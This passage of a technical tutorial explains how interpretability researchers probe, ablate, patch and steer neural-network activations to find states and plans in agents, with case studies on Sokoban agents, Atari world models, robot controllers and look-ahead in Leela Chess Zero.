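where $h$ is the vector of activations. The matrix $A$ has one row of weights per action, $b$ adds a constant to each action's score, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. With three actions and 512 activations, the probe has 1,539 adjustable numbers. Training adjusts only these and leaves the agent's network alone. If the label $y$ is a position or a value, the probe predicts it as $Ah + b$, and ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

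$$\sum \lVert y - (Ah+b) \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert A \rVert^2.$$

The second term discourages large weights, which helps when many activations carry little information.

The test has to use situations that were not in the probe's training data. Neighbouring ticks produce nearly identical activations, so splitting them at random between training and testing could let the probe succeed by matching near-copies. Holding out whole episodes is safer. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) also tests its probes on random play, because an agent that stays within a few states makes those states easier to predict.

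### When one answer dominates

A probe can have high accuracy simply because most labels are the same. For example, each square of an 8 × 8 board might be labelled with the direction in which the agent will next leave it, or "never" if the agent won't go there again. If 54 of the 64 squares are labelled "never", a probe that always predicts "never" is 84% accurate without finding any of the route.

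The F1 score exposes this. For each class, precision $P$ is the share of the probe's answers in that class that are correct, recall $R$ is the share of the class's squares that the probe finds, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The "never" class has a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.92. F1 is zero for each of the four directions. Macro F1 is the unweighted mean of these five scores, about 0.18.

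A second probe could label all ten squares on the route correctly but also assign directions to ten squares off the route, doubling the number of squares labeled with each direction. It too would get 54 squares right, for an accuracy of 84%. Its F1 would be 0.90 for "never" and 0.67 for each direction, so its macro F1 would be 0.71.

Real tasks can be even more lopsided. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026), invalid actions often made up more than 90% of the labels, so the paper reports F1. *When Does Reward Teach State?* instead measures a probe's improvement over always guessing the most common answer, as a fraction of the largest possible improvement. Both probes above would score zero on that measure. The paper also reports balanced accuracy, the average recall across classes, on which they would score 0.20 and 0.96.

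### A probe can work out the action itself

Suppose a layer of the robot's network stores only whether the robot is on square 6 and whether the door is shut, each as 0 or 1. The robot waits only when both are true. A linear probe can add the two numbers and predict "wait" whenever the sum exceeds 1.5. It will predict every wait correctly, even though the layer contains no decision to wait.

This confound affects every action probe. A policy is a function of what the agent has observed and done, so any activation that preserves that information also preserves enough to compute the action, or the action probabilities if the agent samples its actions. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out more generally that a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that have lost no information. In a predictable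 environment, such a probe can also compute later actions, though it then has to reproduce the robot's whole route.

Keeping the probe linear rules out some of these calculations. The mouse on the ice should go right if the ice and the cheese are both normal or both reversed, and left if only one is reversed. If a layer stored the two beliefs as separate numbers, no linear probe could get more than three of the four combinations right. A linear probe that got all four right would show that the layer had already combined the beliefs. Researchers can look for other situations where the action depends on a combination of beliefs that no weighted sum can express.

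A linear probe can miss information that the network holds. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* found that its agent encoded a rough map of the grid nonlinearly. A compromise is to train increasingly powerful probes and report how powerful a probe must be before the score rises.

### What to compare the score with

One baseline is a probe on the raw observation, as in Li and colleagues' criterion for a world model. Another is a probe on an untrained network of the same design. Even random weights mix their inputs, and in a large layer some mixtures will happen to make a combination like the mouse's linearly readable. Comparing the trained network with this baseline shows how much of the probe's score comes from training.

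Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to detect probes that memorise. Their real task was to predict the part of speech of each word in a text. For the control, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
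|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe scored 0.1 points higher, but it was also much more able to memorise. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. In the language model studied, probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

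*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unnatural, since it labels "love" as always a noun or always a verb and so tests only memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially on a randomly initialised model, so control accuracy depends on the activations, not only on the probe.

A more serious problem for agents is that control tasks can detect a probe that memorises actions, but not one that calculates them from other information in the layer. If a researcher assigned a random action to every combination of square and timer, a linear probe would struggle to learn the assignment. The real rule, "wait on square 6 if the door is shut", is far simpler. The probe would therefore have high selectivity even if the layer held only the two facts.

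A better control shuffles labels within groups of similar situations. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether a language model would succeed. Some positions in the text have higher success rates, so the probes could have been reading only the position. To test this, the paper shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. In the corridor, the equivalent control shuffles the robot's actions among moments when it was on the same square. A probe that beats this control reads more than the square, but it may still be reading the timer.

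### Situations that pull the actions apart

Test cases are most informative when the best action, the robot's habitual action and the action it chooses are different:

| Situation | Best | Habitual | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square 3, door open | Forward | Forward | Forward |
| Square 6, door shut, robot waits | Wait | Forward | Wait |
| Square 6, door shut, robot bumps | Wait | Forward | Forward |
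| Square 2, charger moved to square 1, robot waits | Back | Forward | Wait |

The first row, which resembles most of the data, doesn't show what the probe has learned. In the last row, a probe that has learned the robot's habit will predict "forward", one that solves the task independently will predict "back", and only one that tracks the robot's own choice will predict "wait".

Even a probe that answers correctly there may not be reading the robot's choice, because a probe trained on the robot's behaviour can learn its mistakes as a function of the state. To rule this out, the researcher needs cases where the robot makes different choices in the same state. On square 4 with three ticks left, "forward" and "wait" are equally good. If the network breaks the tie with a random number drawn in an early layer, a probe that predicts the outcome must be reading something other than the corridor,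 but that could be the random number rather than the choice that follows from it. If the program draws its random number only after the last layer, no activation contains the choice, and the best possible probe can only match the action probabilities.

### Planners and non-planners in Sokoban

In 2024, Chung and colleagues compared how predictable different kinds of agent are, in what they believed was the first formal study of the question. They predicted an agent's next five moves with a convolutional network followed by a three-layer transformer. This predictor was powerful enough to do much of the calculation itself, so it was essential to have a baseline, which was the same kind of predictor trained on only the board and the agent's current action.

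| Agent | Type | Inner state given to the predictor | Effect on predicting five moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Explicit planner | Most-visited imagined sequence | 40% to 87% |
| Thinker | Explicit planner | All imagined sequences and search statistics | Similar gain |
| DRC | Implicit planner | Memory at each internal step | Moderate gain |
| IMPALA | Non-planner | Final convolutional layer | Moderate gain |

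Since IMPALA gained too, the improvement for DRC is weak evidence of a plan. Chung and colleagues also painted a random empty square blue and had the predictor judge whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The inner states of DRC and IMPALA did not improve these predictions, possibly because the blue square had no effect on reward and the agents ignored it. But the predictor could see the square on the board, so if the agent's memory had held an easily readable route, one might expect it to have helped anyway.

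Chung and colleagues also predicted the behaviour of DRC and IMPALA by simulating each agent's policy for five steps in a learned model of the game. When the model was accurate, this worked better than reading the plans of MuZero and Thinker. They then made accurate modelling harder by shrinking the model, cancelling a quarter of the agent's actions, or displaying the character up to one step from its true position. Action predictions generally worsened less when they were based on plans than when they were based on simulation, but the results for the blue square were mixed.

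These comparisons used plans for one pair of agents and simulation for the other pair, so some of the difference in results may come from the agents rather than the method. Simulation can be the better way to forecast behaviour, but it does not show which activations encode the decision.

### State variables in two Atari simulators

Many probing studies of world models look for the state of the environment. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probes IRIS and DIAMOND, two learned simulators of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS converts each image into 16 discrete codes and predicts the codes that follow, while DIAMOND generates the next image by gradually removing noise. The labels were the ball and paddle positions, plus the score in Breakout, for 10,000 frames of each game. The table gives $R^2$ for linear probes in Breakout, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than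 always guessing the average.

| Source | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS, best layer | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DIAMOND, best layer | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |

The paddle and the score can already be read from the raw pixels, so only the results for the ball's position are evidence that training produced something new. Probe results depended on the choice of layer much more in DIAMOND than in IRIS. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position scored −0.27, while a probe with hidden layers scored 0.91.

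This study locates state variables, not decisions. None of its labels is an action, and Zhang probed the simulators rather than the policies of agents that play in them. The player controls the paddle, but the paddle's current position reflects only moves already made. Zhang also shifted IRIS's activations along the probes' directions and found that larger shifts changed the model's predictions more. Shifts in almost any direction might do that, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions.

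### Looking ahead while foraging

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in model-free agents in a more open-ended environment. In ForageWorld, which they built on Craftax, an agent roams a 96 × 96 grid, sees only the 9 × 11 squares around it, and has to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. They trained ridge regressions to predict the agent's position relative to its starting point from the 512 numbers that make up its memory, with a separate regression for each number of steps into the past or future. They used the first 75% of each episode for training and the rest for testing. The predictions beat a baseline of average displacement up to 50 to 100 steps into the future, and about as far into the past.

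Where an agent will be in 50 steps depends heavily on where it is now, so this result is weaker evidence of long-range planning than Simmons-Edler and colleagues take it to be. A regression given the agent's true position and heading would have been a stronger baseline. The decoder also recovered positions about as far into the past as into the future, which suggests that it mainly read the current position.

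The agents were also trained to report their own position. Without that objective, decoding fell to chance. The agents did worse in large arenas but still moved in much the same patterns, so those patterns don't seem to depend on the information the decoder had read.

The same study suggests a more direct test. It modelled 7,978 choices of which food patch to revisit, using each patch's history, such as how recently the agent had been there and how many cows it had seen. A probe could be trained to predict the chosen patch from the agent's memory well before the agent arrives. If the probe beat a model given the patch histories and the agent's position, that would be better evidence of a plan.

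### Finding features without labels

A probe can find only what the researcher thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that converts each activation vector $h$ into a longer list $z$ with mostly zero entries, then reconstructs $h$ from it:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(Wh + c), \qquad \hat h = Dz + e.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$, so the autoencoder has to reconstruct the activations accurately while keeping the sum of the entries of $z$ small. Ideally, each entry, called a feature, corresponds to one thing the network represents.

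*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied this to an agent that sorts shapes into four buckets. One of two hidden rules determines which bucket accepts each shape, and the agent can discover which rule applies only by trying a move. It often tried one rule first and switched after a rejection. In one episode it wrongly put a triangle in bucket 2, then correctly chose bucket 3. The features for bucket 2 were active on the first move and those for bucket 3 on the second, so the features followed the agent's choice and not the correct answer.

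Together, the features selected for a bucket were active whenever the agent chose that bucket, but on average only 51% of the decisions that activated them were choices of that bucket. The method was also partly supervised, because Tan and colleagues trained the autoencoder to reproduce the agent's action scores too. They read the activations at the points where the network outputs its choice, and they didn't test the effect of changing a feature.

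Larger robot controllers have so many features that naming them by eye is unreliable. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, fixed a list of possible names in advance. Some describe states, such as "bowl grasped", and others describe decisions, such as "gripper closing next". A feature keeps its name only if the description is true at least 90% of the times the feature is active in new episodes. For the controller OpenVLA, the new episodes included a new task. Some of its features passed this test, but no names passed for single activations, random directions, shuffled labels or an untrained copy of the network. On two other controllers, some names for movements also passed for single activations in the part that produces actions.

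Separate names for states and decisions can help explain a failure. If the gripper closes short of the bowl, the controller may have misjudged the bowl's position or closed too early. When "gripper closing next" is active and "gripper near bowl" is not, the method reports an early decision to close. But the reports were right about the type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to gaps in their list of names.

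The names describe only what each feature predicts, so Ahmed and colleagues held individual features at high values while the controllers ran in simulation. In OpenVLA, this moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 movements. In another controller, π0.5, raising a feature that predicted movement along $+x$ reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, whereas raising random features gave 48%. Pushing π0.5's activations along every direction that predicted the decision, including those found by ordinary probes trained with labels, made the arm move opposite to the predicted movement.

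## Testing a candidate by intervention

Before intervening, it is best to write down the expected action. A researcher who counted only how often intervening on π0.5's activations changed the arm's movement would have scored movements opposite to the expected ones as successes.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation takes information away. If $h$ is the vector of activations at one place in the network, the researcher replaces it with zeros, or with its average over many situations, $\bar h$, and lets the rest of the network run as usual. To remove only what lies along one direction $v$ of length 1, such as a direction that a probe has found, the researcher sets

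$$h' = h - \big(v \cdot (h - \bar h)\big)\,v.$$

Every situation then has the same value along $v$, the average, and all other directions keep their values. If the robot makes mistakes in situations it used to handle correctly, its decisions depended on the information along $v$.

Activation patching replaces $h$ with $h^*$, the activation at the same place in a run on a different input. For a single direction, the new activation is

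$$h' = h + \big(v \cdot (h^* - h)\big)\,v.$$

Suppose the robot is on square 6 in two runs. It goes forward in the first, where the door is open, and waits in the second, where the door is shut. Copying a candidate from the second run into the first tests necessity. If the robot now waits, going forward depended on the candidate's value. Copying the candidate from the first run into the second tests sufficiency. If the robot now goes forward into the shut door, the candidate was enough to produce that action, even with the rest of the network unchanged.

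Steering adds a chosen multiple of a candidate direction to the representation, $h' = h + \alpha v$. This tests whether adding the direction is sufficient to change the agent's decision, though the amount added may never occur naturally.

A representation can be necessary for a decision without being sufficient, or the reverse. Suppose the network stores "go" in two places. If the robot moves when either is on, switching one on is enough to move it, but erasing one changes nothing. If the robot moves only when both are on, erasing either one stops it, but switching on just one does nothing. A researcher who only erases representations, or only switches them on, will miss one of these arrangements.

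Researchers often measure the effect in log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of an action. On this scale, a fall from 5% to 1% is slightly larger than a fall from 50% to 18%. Log odds can therefore show an effect on an action the agent was unlikely to take anyway.

### Controls

Copying a record of the door could also make the robot go forward, so it takes several donor runs, not just one pair of runs, to show that a candidate is a plan. Suppose the robot is on square 6, the door opens in one tick, and the robot waits. The table lists the expected next action after copying each kind of variable from each of three other runs.

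| Donor run | Record of the door and timer | Record of the square | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square 6, door open, robot goes forward | Forward | Wait | Forward |
| Square 2, door opens in one tick, robot goes forward | Wait | Forward | Forward |
| Square 6, door opens in three ticks, robot waits | Wait | Wait | Wait |

Only the plan makes the robot go forward in both of the first two rows. In the third row, the action should not change. If it does, the edit has damaged something or transferred more than the researcher intended. Patching the cheese channels of the maze-solving network failed this control in some mazes.

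The usual control for steering is a random direction of equal length. This is a weak test in a large layer, because a random direction barely overlaps with the direction that matters. In 768 dimensions, the overlap is typically only $1/\sqrt{768}$, or about 0.04, so a random push of length 10 moves the activation by about 0.4 along that direction. A direction computed from shuffled labels is a harder test. If the researcher found $v$ by subtracting the average activation before "wait" from the average before "forward", they can shuffle the labels, repeat the subtraction, and stretch the result, which will be short, to the length of $v$. This direction follows the natural spread of the activations but has no connection with the action. The equivalent control for patching is to make the same replacement at unrelated positions, such as other squares of a game board.

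The next action is also too narrow a measure of an edit's effect. On square 4 with three ticks left, the robot's plan is "forward, forward, wait, forward". Changing it to "forward, wait, forward, forward" makes no difference until the second step. If the robot makes a new plan at every tick, the edit may be gone by then, so the researcher has to repeat it. Following the robot to the end also shows whether it still reaches the charger after the edit or just wanders.

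### Edits that mislead

An edit can produce activations unlike any that occurred during training. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that this happens often across a wide range of methods, and notes that some experiments multiply a feature's value by up to 15.

An edit doesn't have to be large to have this effect. Suppose two activations each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, because both register that the door is shut. If a patch sets one to $+1$ and leaves the other at $-1$, each value is ordinary but the combination almost never occurs. The Mahalanobis distance,

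$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)},$$

takes the correlation into account. Here $a$ is the edited activation, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of normal activations. The pair $(1, 1)$ has a distance of about 1, and $(1, -1)$ has a distance of about 14.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting reward models, uses this distance to flag suspicious patches, with a default threshold of 2. That threshold suits a single number, but for a vector of 768 independent, normally distributed numbers, an ordinary activation has a distance of about $\sqrt{768}$, or 28, so it's safer to set the threshold from real activations. The library also classifies a flagged patch as harmful if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the runs. Under that rule, a patch to a real decision variable would be classified as harmful if the researcher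 pushed the variable a little too far.

Researchers have tried to keep edits closer to normal activity. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) lists several approaches, including drawing replacement values from other inputs, choosing the ablation value that distorts the network least, and projecting steered activations back onto the range a second model has learned.

A patch along a single direction can mislead in a subtler way, by activating a pathway that the network does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with three hidden units. Suppose that an input $x$ sets them to $(x, 0, x)$, and that the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no connection to the output and the second is dormant, so only the third does any work. Now patch along the direction halfway between the first two units, from a run with $x = 5$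 into a run with $x = 1$:

| | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Original run | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Donor run | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Patch along the direction | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Patch both units completely | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

The patch along the direction produces exactly the donor's output by using the variation in the disconnected unit to switch on the dormant one, so the match doesn't show that the network stores $x$ along that direction. Patching both units completely reveals the problem because it has no effect. Another check is to remove the disconnected part of the direction and patch along what remains, which here is the dormant unit alone. This also has no effect, because the dormant unit is zero in both runs.

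Checking the size of the edit would not have helped, because, as *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out, such an edit is never longer than the natural difference between the two runs. The paper also cites a real language model in which patching one direction in a layer weakened the preference for the correct answer by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer gave −8% on the same measure. But a direction that the researchers in that case considered genuine also had a larger effect than patching everything at the same place, so a gap between the two results is a reason to investigate further but isn't conclusive. Wu and colleagues dispute how common the problem is in practice and argue that such effects can still be meaningful.

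The danger grows when a search algorithm picks the direction that best produces the desired change, because a dormant pathway can produce that change as well as one the model normally uses. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* also cites a proof that any network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping between them is flexible enough.

Ablation can also fail in the opposite way, by missing something the network uses. If a later layer receives the same information by another route, ablating one route hardly changes the output. Cutting both routes at once reveals that the network uses the information, provided the researcher knows where the other route is. Redundant copies of a decision are a larger problem, which no single ablation solves.

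Interventions also tend to work better the closer they are to the output. Overwriting the action scores changes what the robot does every time, but this shows only that the scores determine the action. An equally specific effect from an intervention several layers earlier is more informative.

### Looking for look-ahead in Leela

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess engine built on a neural network. In normal play it combines the network with a tree search, much as MuZero does. Interpretability researchers usually turn the search off, so the network picks a move in a single pass and any look-ahead has to happen inside its 15 layers. A bot playing this way has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

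Leela is a transformer that keeps a vector of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which pass information between squares. Each head computes a 64 × 64 table of weights that determine how much information each square receives from every other. The score for a move depends only on the final vectors of two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on (the target square).

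*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) looks for representations of future moves on the squares those moves involve. It counts each player's turn as one move, so the first and third moves belong to the same player. In one of its puzzles, White's knight moves to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network computes that the knight sacrifice works, it presumably represents something about the rook on h4.

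The experiment started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and used a much weaker network to remove the easy ones. A puzzle stayed in only if the weak network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at most 10% and Leela gave each of them at least 50%. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was fairly forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

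Patching needs a second position for each puzzle. "Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" creates one by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving a piece. It keeps only changes that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but hardly affect a weaker network. If the winning move is a knight move, moving a pawn to attack the knight's landing square would be a poor choice, because even a network using a shallow rule of thumb would respond to it. A change that affects only the stronger network is more likely to involve look-ahead.

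They then ran Leela on the original position and replaced the vector of one square in one layer with the vector from the altered position. In the early layers, the square they had altered mattered most, since it was the only difference in the input. The target square of the third move became important in the middle layers, and the target square of the first move mattered most in the late layers. After layer 10, patching the third move's target reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the unrelated squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55. This comparison is demanding because it compares one square chosen in advance with whichever of about 61 others had the largest effect.

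### The heads that carry the future back

The third move can affect the first only if information travels between their target squares. When Jenner and colleagues patched one attention head at a time, L12H12 had by far the largest effect. They therefore zeroed the single weight through which this head passes information from the third move's target to the first move's target. This lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

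Other heads seem to compute what the third move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In the example, they would block information leaving h4 through the rook heads, so that the network could still consider the rook's move to h4 but not what the rook would do there. This kind of edit lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with more than three moves. Blocking the heads for other pieces or blocking a random square had little effect.

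They also trained a probe to find the third move's target square, using the same mathematical form as an attention head:

$$P(t_3 = y) = \text{softmax}_y\big(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1} + c\big).$$

Here $t_1$ and $t_3$ are the target squares of the first and third moves, $h_y$ is the vector of square $y$, and training adjusts $U$, $V$ and $c$. The probe was 92% accurate after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

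The results depend heavily on the choice of puzzles. In 83% of them, up from 47% before filtering, the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece. In the remaining puzzles the effects were generally much weaker, and cutting L12H12's crucial weight did less than cutting all its other weights. Jenner and colleagues claim only that Leela looks ahead in some positions.

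It's less clear that the represented third move is a plan. The network receives only the current position and has no memory, so it computes everything again when the rook is due to move. The earlier representation of the rook on h4 therefore can't be what moves the rook. It's closer to a forecast of the network's own play, which helps the network judge the sacrifice. The forecast influences the current action, as a plan does, but writing a different rook move there would not commit the network to playing it. The patching experiments also test mainly for necessity. They show that the network favors the sacrifice less when the information on h4 is wrong, but not that inserting a chosen future would make the network play the first move that leads to it. Researchers have come closer to showing this in Sokoban.

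### Seven moves and two lines of play

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied moves further ahead, the fifth and seventh, which are the player's third and fourth. He sorted the puzzles by which moves share a target square. In the pattern 11223, for example, the first two moves land on one square, the next two on a second and the fifth on a third.

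Patching the fifth move's target had a strong effect in the pattern 11223 and almost none in 11233, where the opponent's fourth move and the player's fifth land on the same square. Head L12H12 sometimes carried information directly from the fifth move's target to the first's. It mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, while head L12H17 mattered more when it did not. For the seventh move, the patching effect was small, and a probe was only slightly more accurate than one on a random network. "Up to seven moves ahead" therefore describes the furthest lookahead Cruz could detect, rather than how far Leela usually looks.

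A probe could accurately read the opponent's moves, the second and fourth, yet patching their target squares had no significant direct effect in any pattern where those squares were distinct. Cruz suggests that the network uses this information indirectly. Jenner and colleagues offer two other possible explanations for the second move: the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, and a network that failed to account for the opponent's best reply would not rate the first move any lower.

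Cruz also tested whether Leela considers more than one line of play. He used puzzles where the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and predicted each continuation with high confidence. About 600 of four million puzzles qualified. Patching the target square of either line's first move raised the odds of the other line's first move. Patching the target square of the alternative line's third move often raised the odds of the main line's first move too.

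The result for the first moves is almost automatic. The probabilities sum to 1, so weakening one of two leading moves strengthens the other. The result for the third moves is more informative, because it suggests that each line's later moves support its own first move. L12H12 also seemed to work on the two lines separately. But the network could use each line's later moves to score its first move, and compare the two lines only in the final softmax. Cruz concludes that the network considers several sequences, but says he can't tell whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

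### Puzzles that Leela solves and then gets wrong

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela gets right, but Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked at those it gets wrong. They read out a move at each layer with the logit lens, which in effect ablates all later layers by setting their contributions to zero and passes the result to the output. The moves made sense as chess and became stronger with depth. In a tournament between the layers, the rating rose from 351 at the input to 1,670 at the second-to-last layer and 2,268 for the full network.

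Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the correct move ranked first at some earlier layer but not in the network's final output. Using almost the same filters as before, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. They also required the full network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the correct moves before it had been played. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles and ends in checkmate in almost half. In 68.3% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela played a quiet move instead of the correct one.

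A move could reach the top of one of 15 lists by luck, or because a simple rule favours checks and captures. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching gave the same pattern across layers, with somewhat smaller effects. They counted a puzzle as showing look-ahead if patching the third move's target square did more harm than 95% of patches to random squares, and 85.9% of the puzzles did. A probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

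They also tested whether the earlier layers needed look-ahead to find the answer. In 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the correct move ranked first at the second-to-last layer, they cut the weight in L12H12 that connects the third move's target to the first move's target, both alone and together with the corresponding weight in a later head, L13H3.

| What they cut | Correct move no longer on top | Log odds fall by more than 1 |
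|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead weight in L12H12 | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| All other 4,095 weights in L12H12 | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| Largest other weight in L12H12 | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Look-ahead weights in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% | 26.6% |
| Largest other weight in each of the two heads | 7.5% | 1.7% |

The controls matter because the correct move was often only narrowly on top, with a median probability of 39%, so even an irrelevant cut could displace it. Cutting both heads had a larger effect than cutting one, which suggests that L13H3 partly makes up for the loss of L12H12. The figures don't show whether L13H3 contributes more after L12H12 is cut or carries the same information all along.

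In more than half of these puzzles, the correct move was still ranked first even with both weights cut. Sandmann and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds because the information can take other routes. The model may also have found some of the moves using simpler rules. There is good evidence that look-ahead still runs in most forgotten puzzles, but weaker evidence that it produced the correct answer in each of them.

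### What overrides the look-ahead

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela has learned a general preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in puzzles built around sacrifices. To measure it, they used scoring terms from an older version of the chess engine Stockfish, such as the safety of one's own king or the threats that the opponent poses. If $c$ is one of these terms and $\pi(m)$ is the probability of move $m$, the preference is the average change that the network's moves would bring about:

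$$\Delta c = \sum_m \pi(m)\,\big(c(\text{after } m) - c(\text{before})\big).$$

The later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected Leela's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

They then steered against this preference. For each term and layer, they used positions from ordinary games to calculate the direction $v$ that raises $\Delta c$ fastest on average. They scaled this direction to the average length of an activation and added $\alpha$ times the result to every square's vector. The best setting, $\alpha = -0.5$ after the second-to-last layer, reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats. On 10,000 general puzzles, Leela then solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had solved before. A puzzle counted as solved only if Leela found every move of the line or gave checkmate. On the separate set of forgotten puzzles, it recovered 71.7%. Fifty random directions,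 each with its strength chosen in the same way, did much worse.

The edit is large, at half the length of the activation, and some of its success has a simpler explanation. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so anything that makes Leela more aggressive will tend to help. The same setting also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so it did more than release answers the network had already found. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether the best directions favoured certain types of move. That preference explained part of the effect, but three of the four safety-related terms still worked better than their link to those types would predict.

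They also steered after an early layer, by making Leela attach more importance to the weakness of the opponent's king. This worked nearly as well, although about three quarters of the gain in the correct move's log odds arose in the final layer. An intervention can therefore work far from where the network makes the error.

### Influencing a choice without settling it

In one forgotten puzzle, cutting the look-ahead weight in L12H12 lowered the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. Look-ahead clearly influenced the output, but Leela played the wrong move either way. Log odds alone would show a strong causal effect, but an effect on a move Leela wouldn't have played anyway isn't enough to pass the control test. Researchers should therefore report how often the chosen action changes to the predicted one, along with the change in log odds. Language-model agents can also represent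 an action's value without acting on it.

The choice between the sacrifice and the quiet move seems to happen very late. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step, so only the final feed-forward step could have displaced it. A decision variable is hard to identify there because almost any edit will change the move. Sandmann and colleagues don't describe how the final step displaces the correct move. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) replaces a chess network's attention and feed-forward steps with sparser, more readable versions, which might help.

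Leela's second output, which estimates the chances of winning, averaged only 21.6% in the starting positions of forgotten puzzles, compared with 63.0% in solved puzzles. In the forgotten puzzles, it rose to 75.6% after the correct move was on the board. Neither output therefore indicated the win in the starting position, even though some of the layers beneath them favoured the move that leads to it, so it would also be too strong to say that Leela knows the right move and ignores it.

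The final layer doesn't generally do harm, either. When Sandmann and colleagues took the move from the second-to-last layer instead, Leela got 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles right but only 76.7% of the solved ones. It gained about 3,800 puzzles in the first set and lost about 5,500 in the second.

With search turned back on, the network's preference no longer determines which move the engine plays. The engine found the correct move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when it could examine 8 positions, and in 97.8% when it could examine 800.

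## A worked case: the plan inside a Sokoban-playing network

Unlike Leela, a network with memory can store a plan and carry it out over many steps. The best-studied example is DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), an agent that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Chung and colleagues' forecasting experiments left open whether it plans. One later team decoded and changed a plan stored in the network's memory, and another traced how the weights build such a plan and turn it into moves.

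### A board inside the network

In Sokoban, the agent moves around an 8 × 8 grid with walls and has to push four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

DRC is model-free. A convolutional encoder first processes the board. Three recurrent layers then update their memories in turn, repeating this for three rounds, called ticks, for a total of nine updates before each move. A small network then reads the last layer's memory and chooses whether to move up, down, left or right.

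Each layer's memory has 32 channels laid out like the board, so every square has 32 numbers. Each update uses 3 × 3 convolutions, so information moves only one square at a time, and what the network stores at a position mostly concerns that part of the board.

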